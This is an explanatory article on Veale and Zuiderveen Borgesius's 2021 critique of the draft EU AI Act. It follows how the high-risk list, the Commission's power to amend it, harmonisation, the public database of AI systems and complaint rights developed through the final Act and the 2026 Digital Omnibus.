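# Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale on the draft EU AI Act's high-risk list and public database

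## The 2021 proposal and the product-safety model behind it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a small number of AI practices, sets detailed requirements for uses that legislators consider high-risk, and puts few or no duties on everything else. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal, the draft Act, on 21 April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, negotiated changes and adopted the final Act in 2024. In July 2026 they amended it through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus.

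In the summer of 2021, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius published *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, an early close reading of the proposal. Veale was then a lecturer in digital rights and regulation at University College London, working on data protection law and machine learning. Zuiderveen Borgesius was a professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen, working on privacy, discrimination and human rights in the context of new technologies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wanted to put the proposal in context, criticise it, and open the debate to people with relevant expertise who might struggle to apply it to an arcane text. They did not try to summarise the whole proposal because they thought it was too complex.

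Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale approved of setting different rules for different levels of risk and of a public database of systems. But they thought the Commission had assembled the draft from 1980s product-safety law, fundamental rights protection, surveillance law and consumer law, and they doubted that these parts worked together. The product-safety part governs high-risk AI. Much of its wording comes from a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product legislation, and many privacy and information lawyers did not know the structure of such legislation.

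The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), the web page that announced the draft, sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The draft would ban uses that pose an unacceptable risk: certain manipulative techniques likely to cause harm, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live remote biometric identification by the police in public places (such as facial recognition on a camera network). High-risk systems could go on the market if they met a list of requirements. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The others are standalone high-risk systems, whose uses Annex III of the Act lists under eight areas, including employment and law enforcement. Limited-risk systems would be subject only to disclosure rules, so that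 people would know they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. For minimal-risk systems, the Commission only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

### The New Legislative Framework

The Commission based the high-risk level on the New Legislative Framework, the model the EU uses to regulate toys, lifts, protective equipment and many other goods. The model dates from 1985, when it was called the New Approach.

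The rules for toy trampolines show how the model works. EU legislation sets broad safety requirements for toys, known as essential requirements. The technical detail is in a harmonised standard, which a European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. The standard for trampolines is EN 71-14:2018. A manufacturer may disregard the standard and find its own way to meet the essential requirements, but if it follows the standard, the law presumes that its product conforms. The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment, checking its own product and paperwork against the requirements. Some kinds of product also need approval from a notified body, typically a private certification firm that a member state has accredited and that the manufacturer chooses. The manufacturer then affixes the CE mark and can sell the trampoline anywhere in the EU. Public officials become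 involved only after this. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on the market, can demand information, impose penalties and have an unsafe product withdrawn.

A drug company, by contrast, cannot sell a drug until a public authority, such as the European Medicines Agency, has assessed the company's evidence and approved the drug. The 2008 decision justifies the lighter treatment of other products by saying that the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and is therefore best placed to do the assessment. The two models have grown somewhat closer, though they still differ in who assesses the product before sale. As Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note, over the previous two decades product-safety law had adopted from medicines regulation the practice of monitoring for harm after sale, and the Commission included such controls in the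 draft Act.

Applying this model to AI gives a great deal of influence to the people who write the standards. The Commission intended to give that work to two private-law organisations, CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation. The draft Act does not name them, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called them arguably its most important actors. Following a standard is cheaper and less legally risky for a provider than interpreting phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" for itself, so most providers would follow the standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore described standardisation as "where the real rule-making in the Draft AI Act will occur".

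Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale had two worries about relying on private standards. First, consumer groups already struggle to take part in standard-setting for ordinary products, most of the communities that AI systems affect have no experience of it, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the result. Second, EU law limits how far the Commission may delegate rule-making to private bodies, and the EU's Court of Justice had begun to treat private standards as open to judicial review. Even a trampoline standard involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, but a standard for hiring software would involve judgements about discrimination, which makes the delegation harder to defend as merely technical.

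The standards have also come late. In 2021 the Commission expected the first in 2024 or 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the two organisations missed the April 2025 deadline and its extension to August 2025. By October 2026 one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, the legislator gave this delay and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

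The 2021 article identified the national authorities as the other weak point. Market surveillance authorities are usually government departments or regulatory agencies, and EU law does not guarantee their independence from government as it does for data protection authorities. The draft Act would have had them look for undisclosed deepfakes on social networks and scrutinise automated welfare decisions, work very different from inspecting products such as toys. They would have relied mainly on companies for information. Organisations using an AI system had to report new risks to its provider, and the provider had to report risks and breaches to the authority. Unlike data protection law, the draft Act gave people harmed by an AI system no right to lodge a complaint with the authority, though an authority could take such a complaint into account. The Commission estimated that enforcement would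 need between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff in each member state. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called this "dangerously optimistic" and pointed out that the larger data protection authorities employ hundreds.

### Provider and deployer

Like product-safety law, the draft Act concentrated on manufacturers. Its central figure is the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system professionally. The draft Act called the deployer the "user", which is easy to misread. When an employer uses an AI system to rank CVs, the user is the employer, not the job applicant.

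Suppose that a software firm sells a CV-screening tool to an employer. The firm is the provider. Before the first sale, the draft Act required it to:

- run a documented process for managing the tool's risks, inside a wider quality management system;
- train and test the tool on relevant and representative data;
- write the technical documentation and the instructions for use;
- build in automatic logging, and design the tool so that a human can oversee it;
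- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- carry out the conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and affix the CE mark;
- register the tool in the EU database, a Commission-run register of standalone high-risk systems that is largely open to the public.

After the sale the firm had to go on monitoring the tool, report serious incidents and correct any breach it discovered.

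The employer, as deployer, had a much shorter list of duties. It had to use the tool according to the instructions, monitor how the tool worked, and keep the logs that it controlled. Where the employer controlled the input data, it had to ensure the data were relevant to the tool's purpose. If it noticed a serious incident or a malfunction, it had to stop using the tool and tell the provider. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that no earlier instrument under the New Legislative Framework had placed obligations on users after installation or first use.

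The scheme relied heavily on the provider, including for human oversight. The draft Act did not directly require the employer to have a competent person check the rankings; the employer only had to follow the provider's instructions. A provider willing to take regulatory risk could write undemanding instructions, and an employer that followed them would not be liable. An earlier version, leaked before publication, would have required the provider to specify measures allowing the person in charge to reject the tool's output without fear of negative consequences, and the employer to put those measures in place. The Commission dropped this requirement and referred instead to the employer's discretion in organising its own resources.

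An employer that puts its own name on the tool, changes the tool's intended purpose or substantially modifies it becomes a provider and takes on the provider's duties. An employer that builds a screening tool for its own recruitment is both provider and deployer.

### Who checks the provider

In the example, no outsider would have examined the CV-screening tool before the employer started using it. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, the draft Act prescribed internal control, in which the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation and checks that both meet the requirements. Credit-scoring systems from regulated banks would have gone through banking supervision instead. The final Act keeps the internal control procedure. In the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure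 Based on Internal Control*, the provider "verifies" and "examines" at each step.

Biometrics was a narrow exception. Providers of remote biometric identification systems needed a notified body only if they had not fully applied harmonised standards or, in their absence, specifications from the Commission. Once such standards existed, these providers could assess themselves too. Since the Commission hoped to have standards ready before the Act applied, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that notified bodies created specially for the AI Act might never be needed, despite the pages of rules for them in the draft. Only one standard had been published by October 2026, so that part of their forecast now looks less certain. But when the European Union drew up categories for designating notified bodies in the Digital Omnibus, biometric systems were still the only Annex III systems that needed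 them.

The European Commission defended this arrangement in the memorandum that accompanied the draft. It described AI as a very innovative sector in which auditing expertise was only then accumulating, and reasoned that thorough internal checks, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, could be an effective solution at this early stage. It also reserved the power to extend outside assessment to the other seven areas later. The Commission's argument has some merit, because notified bodies don't guarantee rigour. According to the 2021 article, little is known about what they do in practice, partly because they often outsource the work. But the article also drew on research showing that, besides certifying, these firms explain the rules to companies and tell regulators how the rules are working. With almost no notified bodies involved, the authorities would lose that source of knowledge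 too.

The argument for self-assessment depends on the enforcement that is supposed to follow it, and an authority with a handful of extra staff cannot inspect products it has never heard of. This is why classification and registration matter so much. The vendor of the CV-screening tool owes the duties listed above only if the tool counts as high-risk. Even then, the vendor judges its own compliance, and the entry in the EU database may be the first sign to anyone outside the two companies that the tool exists.

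### Chronology

- **21 April 2021:** the Commission publishes the draft Act.
- **31 July 2021:** date of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's article.
- **13 June 2024:** date of the final Act, which enters into force on 1 August 2024.
- **16 and 29 June 2026:** Parliament and then the Council approve the Digital Omnibus.
- **8 July 2026:** date of the Digital Omnibus, which enters into force on 27 July, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.
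- **2 December 2027:** new starting date for the classification rules, requirements and duties concerning standalone high-risk systems. For AI in regulated products the date is 2 August 2028.

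## The list of high-risk uses and the power to change it, 2021 to 2026

Under the draft Act, an AI system could qualify as high-risk in two ways. One, set out in Article 6(1), covered AI systems that were regulated products or safety components of such products, but only if EU safety law required an outside body, rather than the manufacturer alone, to assess the product before sale.

Article 6(2) covered standalone systems, using the list in Annex III. The list had eight areas: biometric identification and categorisation; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment and the management of workers; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democracy. A system was high-risk under this list only if its provider intended it for a specific use case within one of these areas. Under education, for example,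 the draft listed systems that decide who gets into a school and systems that assess students, but not systems that plan the school timetable.

### Adding a use case, and the limit on adding an area

Lawmakers could not foresee every harmful use of AI, so Article 7 of the 2021 draft let the Commission add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, by delegated act. A new use had to fall within one of the annex's eight areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as that of a use already listed. To compare risks, the Commission had to consider, among other things, how widely people used the system, what harm it had already done, whether those affected could opt out, how easily someone could reverse the outcome, and whether other EU law already offered redress. Parliament or the Council could veto an addition.

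Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the Commission could use this power to add entries under the existing area headings but not to add a ninth area. In a footnote, they gave the example of biometric categorisation systems, which sort people into groups by their bodily features. The draft put only a weak disclosure duty on these systems, but the Commission could have moved them all into the high-risk list by delegated act because the heading of the first area already mentioned categorisation.

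Two further examples, neither from the 2021 article, illustrate the limit of the Commission's power to add uses to the list. The first is an insurer that uses AI to set each customer's health insurance premium. The draft did not list insurance, but it did list credit scoring under essential private services. In both uses, a company scores a person, and a bad score makes something the person needs expensive or unobtainable. The Commission could therefore plausibly have added insurance pricing under Article 7.

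An ordinary web shop might use AI to show each visitor a different price for the same running shoes. Such prices can disadvantage whole groups of people, and visitors may never notice. But running shoes are hardly an essential service, and none of the other seven headings comes close to covering this use. One could stretch the essential services heading to include a shop that sells groceries or medicines. For most web shops, though, the Commission could not have used Article 7, however strong its evidence of harm.

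### The cliff edge

This gap would matter less if each member state could regulate the web shop. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the draft Act might prevent that through maximum harmonisation. When an EU law fully harmonises a subject, member states may not keep or adopt stricter rules on it. They must set aside conflicting national law and admit products that comply with the EU rules.

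How much a law harmonises depends partly on its scope, and the draft's scope was very wide. It set rules for marketing and using "AI systems", a term it defined to include logic-based and statistical techniques, so the definition covered some features of most software. Yet nearly all its duties applied only to small subsets of those systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found this mismatch unusual, because earlier laws under the New Legislative Framework required stricter assessment of riskier products but did not usually harmonise matters on which they imposed no requirements.

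Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale concluded that the draft fully harmonised the marketing of all AI systems, high-risk or not. A country that wanted to cap the carbon footprint of AI systems sold on its territory, or to require accessibility features, would have to rely on narrow exceptions in the EU treaties and get the Commission's approval.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were less certain how far the draft harmonised rules on the use of AI, because earlier product-safety law offered little to compare it with. The draft could be read as harmonising all use of AI. Its first recital, part of the explanatory preamble, supported this reading by stating that member states could not restrict the use of AI systems unless the regulation explicitly authorised it. The draft could also be read as harmonising only certain aspects of use, such as transparency, and leaving the rest to national law. The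 EU's Court of Justice had taken a similar approach in *Philip Morris*, where tobacco companies challenged a directive that left room for national rules such as plain packaging. But that directive stated that it harmonised only "certain aspects" of packaging and labelling, and it had a clause letting member states go further. The draft Act had no such wording for AI systems in general. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius were therefore unsure whether France could keep its transparency rules for algorithms in the public sector.

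Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale also had a fallback argument that did not depend on maximum harmonisation. Even where a state remains free to legislate, a company can challenge a restriction on a product's use as a barrier to trade if it substantially impedes access to the market, since people have little interest in buying a product they may not use. The state can defend its rule on public-interest grounds, but the Court increasingly examines whether such a rule is proportionate, respects fundamental rights and is legally certain. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale were uneasy about national rules on AI at work because the Court had used free-movement law against collective action by trade unions in *Viking* and *Laval*.

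Zuiderveen Borgesius and Veale concluded that the draft might create a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems, which would face many rules, and a mass of other systems, which the EU would hardly regulate and member states could not regulate either, or only at the risk of constant litigation. They accepted uniform rules for high-risk systems, whose requirements may be complex, but objected to extending the ban on national rules to all other systems. They warned that the Act might end up deregulating more than it regulated.

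The mismatch between scope and duties is plain from the text, but it is contested whether the Act, by covering all AI systems, pre-empts member states from regulating any of them. A recital is not an operative rule, and a court could hold that a law harmonises only the matters its articles regulate. *Philip Morris* suggests that the Court will look for a narrow reading when a broad one causes trouble, but the case law does not settle the matter. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius themselves quoted the EU law scholar Stephen Weatherill, who called the Court's decisions on minimum harmonisation "a mess". Pre-emption was therefore a serious legal risk rather than a certain result, and on the question of use they presented it that way.

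The web shop example shows that the risk also depends on how a country writes its law. A national ban on selling AI pricing software would be directly open to the argument about marketing. A ban on personalised prices, whether calculated with AI or by hand, is a rule about trading practices, and it is harder to see why a law on AI systems should displace it. Such a ban could still face difficulties under free-movement law. EU data protection, discrimination and consumer law would also still apply to the shop, and consumer law requires traders to disclose that they have personalised a price by automated means. The drop is therefore steep mainly for protections specific to AI, such as testing, documentation and human oversight.

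The draft preserved other national duties for users of high-risk systems. Oddly, this made it legally safer for a member state to add rules for those systems than to regulate systems for which the EU had done almost nothing.

Some of the original problem remains. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act*, a table of proposed amendments, contains a reworked first recital that still bars national restrictions the regulation does not authorise, and the final Act keeps that sentence. But the final Act defines AI systems more narrowly, which reduces the area in which it can displace national law. It also expressly allows member states to keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, but it has no such clause for the web shop's customers. The worker clause removes much of the worry about rules on AI at work, though a worker-protection law must still comply with free-movement law.

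### The complaint that the regime asks too much

Many companies had the opposite worry. The best case for it is that Annex III classifies systems by purpose rather than measured risk. A program that rejects job applicants and one that only puts their CVs into a standard layout both serve recruitment. If the law treats them alike, the maker of the layout program must set up risk management, technical documentation and a quality management system to prevent harms that its product can hardly cause. The costs are largely fixed, so they burden small firms most. Some firms will withdraw useful tools, and employers will go back to reading CVs by hand, with any prejudices they have. Makers of regulated products can also face two sets of requirements for the same risk.

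Parliament and the Council accepted part of this in the Digital Omnibus. They acknowledged that delays, including late standards, had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". They also found that the Act's definition of a safety component was unclear and risked making more systems high-risk than the risk-based approach could justify.

Missing standards are a reason to postpone the rules, but not to shorten the list. The layout program is a reason to exempt trivial tools from the list. Neither point addresses Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's concern about uses that were not on the list, because a list can include harmless systems and still miss harmful ones.

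### From the draft list to the final one

The Council began rewriting Article 6 within months. A compromise text of November 2021, drawn up under the Slovenian presidency, put AI systems that are products and AI systems that are safety components into separate paragraphs, but kept the requirement of an outside assessment for both. Every system in Annex III remained high-risk automatically. The text also proposed adding insurance premiums, underwriting and claims to the list. The final Act lists only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so car and home insurance remain outside it. The legislator thus added the first example above directly, without using Article 7.

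The eight areas survived the negotiations, with small changes to their headings. The entries under them rose from 21 to 25.

| Area | Use cases in the draft Act | Main changes in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, live or from recordings | Adds categorisation by sensitive traits, and emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Adds critical digital infrastructure |
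| Education | Admission; assessment of students | Adds choice of a suitable level of education, and detection of cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruitment; promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring | Covers task allocation only where it relies on behaviour or personal traits |
| Essential services | Public benefits; credit scoring; dispatch of emergency services | Adds life and health insurance, and triage of emergency patients |
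| Law enforcement | Seven uses, including lie detectors, assessment of evidence and deepfake detection | Five uses; drops deepfake detection and general crime analytics |
| Migration and borders | Lie detectors; risk assessment; checks of travel documents; asylum and visa applications | Drops document checks; adds systems that detect or identify people |
| Justice and democracy | Help for judges in researching and applying the law | Adds systems meant to influence elections or how people vote |

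In their 2021 article, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the draft treated emotion recognition mainly as a transparency issue, although the technique has little or no scientific basis. The final Act classifies it as high-risk (see the biometrics row) and bans it in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

### The exemption for listed systems

The largest change to the second route is Article 6(3). In the draft, a system on the list was high-risk, full stop. Under the final Act it escapes if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

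- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common layout.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a written assessment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. A tool that checks whether a teacher's marks are out of line with that teacher's usual marking is an example.
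- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

The exemption does not apply to listed systems that profile people. These are always high-risk, as Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, emphasises. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants does this, so the exemption will rarely help providers whose systems most affect the people being assessed.

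The provider decides whether its system qualifies, much as it assesses its own compliance under the rest of the regime. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, and register the system. In 2023 Parliament proposed a stricter procedure, in which the provider would notify a national authority, which would have three months to object. The final Act has no such step. Providers have an incentive to read the four conditions broadly, since breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

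Much therefore depends on what "narrow" and "preparatory" mean. The final Act required the Commission to publish guidelines, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published drafts on 19 May. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state, in the part on general principles, that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of one by early December 2026.

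### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed classification only under the product route and left Annex III, the exemption and Article 7 as they were. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety are not safety components, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still is. Software that shortens the wait for a lift is therefore not a safety component unless a fault in it could injure a passenger. If a product needs an outside assessment only because of, say, radio interference, that assessment no longer makes the AI in it high-risk.

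The European Union also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties companies may skip because sectoral law already gives equal protection.

One amendment in the Omnibus slightly narrows the gap between the rules for high-risk systems and those for other systems. To find out whether a system discriminates by ethnicity, a developer usually needs data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The draft Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that this left everyone else without one. The amendment extends the exception, under strict conditions, to deployers and to systems that are not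 high-risk. An insurer could now use it to test its car premiums for bias, though the regulation does not require this.

### Article 7 in the final Act, and the reviews

RGPD's *Amendments to Annex III*, an online copy of final Article 7, shows that the Commission may now modify use cases as well as add them. The draft's two conditions for additions apply to both kinds of change, so the use must fall within a listed area and its risk must be at least equivalent to that of uses already listed. The Commission may also remove a use case, which the draft did not allow, if the use no longer poses a significant risk and its removal does not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a change, and either can extend that period by another three.

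The Commission does not appear to have used Article 7, and it probably cannot do so yet. The annotated copy of *Article 7* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the article applies to Annex III. The wording behind that date fits Article 7 awkwardly, because it refers to kinds of AI system, whereas the article addresses only the Commission. If the date is right, the postponement of the high-risk rules has also postponed the Commission's power to extend them. The Commission holds that power for five years from 1 August 2024, so two-thirds of the term would have passed before it could act. The term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

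Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether Annex III and the list of banned practices need amendment. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, reported that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for the first review. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* reached the Council on 20 May 2026. According to Lewis Silkin, the report flags several uses for possible future regulation, including tenant screening, debt collection, access to essential services beyond life and health insurance, and AI companions and mental health chatbots.

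Some of these would be easier to add under Article 7 than others. Tenant screening fits under essential services, since the Act's recitals give housing as an example. Other kinds of insurance might fit there too. Debt collection is more doubtful, because the heading concerns access to services and their enjoyment. A companion chatbot doesn't obviously belong to any of the eight areas.

For uses like that, the EU needs new legislation. Article 112, reproduced in RGPD's *Evaluation and review*, treats the headings separately from the entries. It requires a report by 2 August 2028 on whether to extend the existing areas or add new ones, and further reports every four years. After a report, the Commission would still have to propose an amendment to the Act, and Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it. That can happen quickly when there is political will. The Commission's review also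 flagged AI that makes sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, and within weeks Parliament and the Council had approved a ban in the Digital Omnibus. They added no area to Annex III in that law, so Article 7 still does not allow the Commission to add personalised prices in an ordinary web shop to the list.

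## The public database as the authors saw it in 2021

The EU database would cover only AI systems listed in Annex III. Article 51 of the European Commission's draft Act required providers to register these systems before putting them on the market or into service. If a provider was based outside the EU, its authorised representative in the EU could register the system instead.

Article 60 put the Commission in charge of the database and opened the contents to the public. Annex VIII listed what the provider had to enter and keep up to date:

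- its own name and contact details, and those of anyone acting for it;
- the system's trade name and intended purpose;
- whether the system was still on the market or in service, or the provider had recalled it;
- the member states where it was or had been available;
- the declaration of conformity, and the notified body's certificate if there was one;
- the instructions for use, except for systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

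The list includes the countries where a system is available but not the customers who use it. An entry for the CV-screening tool might have shown that the vendor sold it in Belgium and Spain, but not which employers there used it.

### The precedent in medical devices

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the Commission had modelled the database on EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices, which was still unfinished in 2021. Two EU regulations of 2017 provide for EUDAMED, one on medical devices and one on laboratory tests of samples such as blood. Among other things, it tracks devices by a unique identifier, which brings the EU into line with the United States, which introduced such identifiers in a 2007 law. If a pacemaker model turns out to be faulty, hospitals can use the identifier to help find the patients who have it. The draft Act also required a reference that made each AI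 system traceable, but software changes more often than a pacemaker, and two customers may run different configurations under one trade name.

In a footnote, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius mentioned another precedent, the notification requirements in early data protection laws. Under the EU's 1995 data protection directive, organisations that processed personal data generally had to notify the national authority, which kept a register that anyone could inspect. Those registers listed the organisations using the data, whereas the draft Act's database would list the makers of the software. The EU abolished the general duty to notify when it adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, reasoning that the duty created paperwork without always improving protection. A register of AI systems could be abolished for the same reason if nobody acts on the entries.

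### What each audience would see

The 2021 article has a table comparing the information that the draft Act would give the public, deployers and the authorities. Deployers would receive the instructions for use along with the system. The provider would keep the technical documentation and have to show it only to bodies involved in regulation or conformity assessment.

| | Basic database entry | Instructions for use | Technical documentation |
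|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | Deployers; through the database, anyone, outside policing and migration | Authorities and notified bodies |
| Purpose of the system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | No | Stated level, with accuracy metrics | Metrics, test logs and test reports |
| Known risks, and performance on particular groups | No | Yes | Detailed information |
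| Data | No | Specifications for input data, where appropriate | Origin, labelling and cleaning of the training data |
| Changes over time | No | Expected lifetime, maintenance and planned changes | Description of every change made |
| Risk management, design choices, development methods | No | No | Detailed descriptions |

Most of what an outsider could learn about how a system behaves was therefore in the instructions. Without them, the public would know that a police force could buy a certain risk-scoring tool and what it was for, but not how often it was wrong or for whom. The police have a reason for some secrecy, since a suspect who knows how a tool works may be able to evade it. But the draft withheld all of the instructions, including the error rates, which seldom help with evasion. People are also least able to opt out of a system when the police or border guards are using it.

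### Finding unlawful systems

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the database made sense for market surveillance authorities, which might otherwise find it hard to locate unlawful AI systems. Inspectors can't check software at a port as they can physical goods. A vendor is unlikely to disclose in an official register that its tool is unlawful, but an inspector who finds an unregistered recruitment tool in an office already has evidence of a breach. For registered tools, the inspector can compare the declared purpose with how employers use them.

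Under the draft Act, a provider that wrongly believed its system was not high-risk would not register it, and nobody searching the database would learn of the mistake.

The Commission wrote in its impact assessment that a public database would also help "other people" uncover unlawful AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius took this to mean journalists and civil society. They cited the legal scholar Amanda Levendowski, who had shown that trademark filings can reveal surveillance products the public otherwise knows very little about. Companies file trademarks for commercial reasons and inform the public only incidentally. Instructions for use would be more informative, because the draft prescribed what they must contain and required deployers to follow them.

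### The missing right to complain

Suppose a journalist reads the published instructions for a system that marks school essays and learns that it is unreliable for pupils who are still learning the language. She then finds a school that uses it for those pupils. She could publish the story and write to the authority, but under the draft neither she nor the pupils could make the authority deal with the matter. Only those with obligations under the Act, such as the provider, could challenge an authority's decisions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that, without clear rights to complain, the public's efforts to use the database to get the Act enforced would be "significantly hampered".

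They used the *Schrems* case as an example of what a complaint can do. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. The authority declined to investigate, Schrems went to court, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that thousands of companies relied on for such transfers. If Schrems had been unable to challenge the refusal, his complaint would probably have gone no further.

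Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius did not claim that a right to complain was enough. Data protection law includes that right, but they described its enforcement as marked by "inaction and paralysis", and they expected enforcement of the AI Act to be worse. They offered the EU Timber Regulation, a product law on illegally logged wood, as a possible model. It required authorities to accept "substantiated concerns" from civil society groups and others, and to try to check the companies involved.

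The legislator answered part of this criticism in Article 85 of the final Act. Anyone with grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own complaint procedures.

More people and organisations can complain under Article 85 than under the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the right to complain belongs to the person whose data are at stake, though an association may act on that person's behalf and, where national law allows it, without being asked. Under Article 85, a journalist, a trade union or a competitor of the provider can complain in their own name.

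Article 85 gives people much weaker rights than the GDPR after they complain. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint to the extent appropriate and tell the complainant about its progress or outcome within three months. If the authority fails to do so, or rejects the complaint, the complainant can go to court. The Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that national courts must fully review the substance of an authority's decision on a complaint. The GDPR also gives people a right to sue the organisation that misused their data. Article 85 contains no deadline, no duty to reply and no right to go to court if the authority does nothing. It leaves other remedies intact, so a complainant may find one in national law, but this will vary by country.

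Article 85, "Right to lodge a complaint", therefore changes less from the draft than its title might suggest. General EU rules on market surveillance already required authorities to have procedures for following up complaints and to consider complaints when deciding what to check. Article 85 makes the complaint route visible and opens it to everyone, but it would not have helped Schrems.

Article 110 of the final Act adds the Act to the laws that consumer organisations can enforce in court through representative actions, which meets the 2021 objection that such groups had no rights. An organisation could use this procedure to challenge an insurer's life insurance prices. The procedure protects consumers against traders, so it is doubtful that an organisation could use it for rejected job applicants, and even more doubtful for people whom a public authority has refused a benefit.

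### When a deployer becomes a provider

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called the database "an interesting innovation" for users who are also providers, such as a company that develops a high-risk system internally, for instance for hiring, and puts it into service for its own use. The draft's definition of putting into service included own use, so the company would have had to register the system and upload instructions, even if only its own recruiters would follow them. An applicant could then have looked up the employer and read what its software was supposed to do. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought this an important tool for accountability, including for matters beyond the Act.

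A company that rebranded, repurposed or substantially modified a system it had bought would also have had to register, because Article 28 of the draft (as copied in European Commission, *COM Proposal 2021-04-21*, 2021) treated it as a provider. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called repurposing a system "off-label" use, a term from medicine. For example, an employer that bought shift-planning software and used it to choose whom to dismiss would have had to declare that use publicly. If a company repurposed or substantially modified a system, the original vendor would no longer have been its provider.

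This gave deployers an incentive to leave the systems they bought unchanged, or to keep quiet about any changes. An authority would have had trouble noticing such changes, since the vendor's entry in the database would look the same.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also expected that firms with in-house systems might go to court, claiming that publication violated their trade secrets. In *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, Spina Alì and Yu examined a related conflict in the draft's conformity assessments, where various bodies would store and share proprietary information. They suggested borrowing solutions from the regulation of medicines.

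The trade secrecy objection to the database looks weaker than it sounds. Annex VIII did not require source code, and design choices and details of the training data belonged in the technical documentation, which the provider did not have to publish. The EU's directive on trade secrets also leaves in place laws that require disclosure in the public interest. A firm would probably have to argue that publication interfered disproportionately with its property or its freedom to do business. It would have a stronger case against publishing a detailed specification of input data than against publishing a statement of purpose or an error rate.

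The draft Act had an exception for systems that continue to learn after the sale. Changes to such a system did not count as substantial modifications if the provider had determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first conformity assessment. A hiring tool might, for example, adjust its rankings every month according to which applicants the recruiters invited. Without the exception, the vendor might have to repeat the assessment every month, and an employer whose recruiters had trained the tool by using it might count as the provider. The exception allowed a tool to become very different from the version the provider had assessed, within limits the provider chose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected many machine-learning systems to fall within the exception and asked whether they should, but they did not propose a different test.

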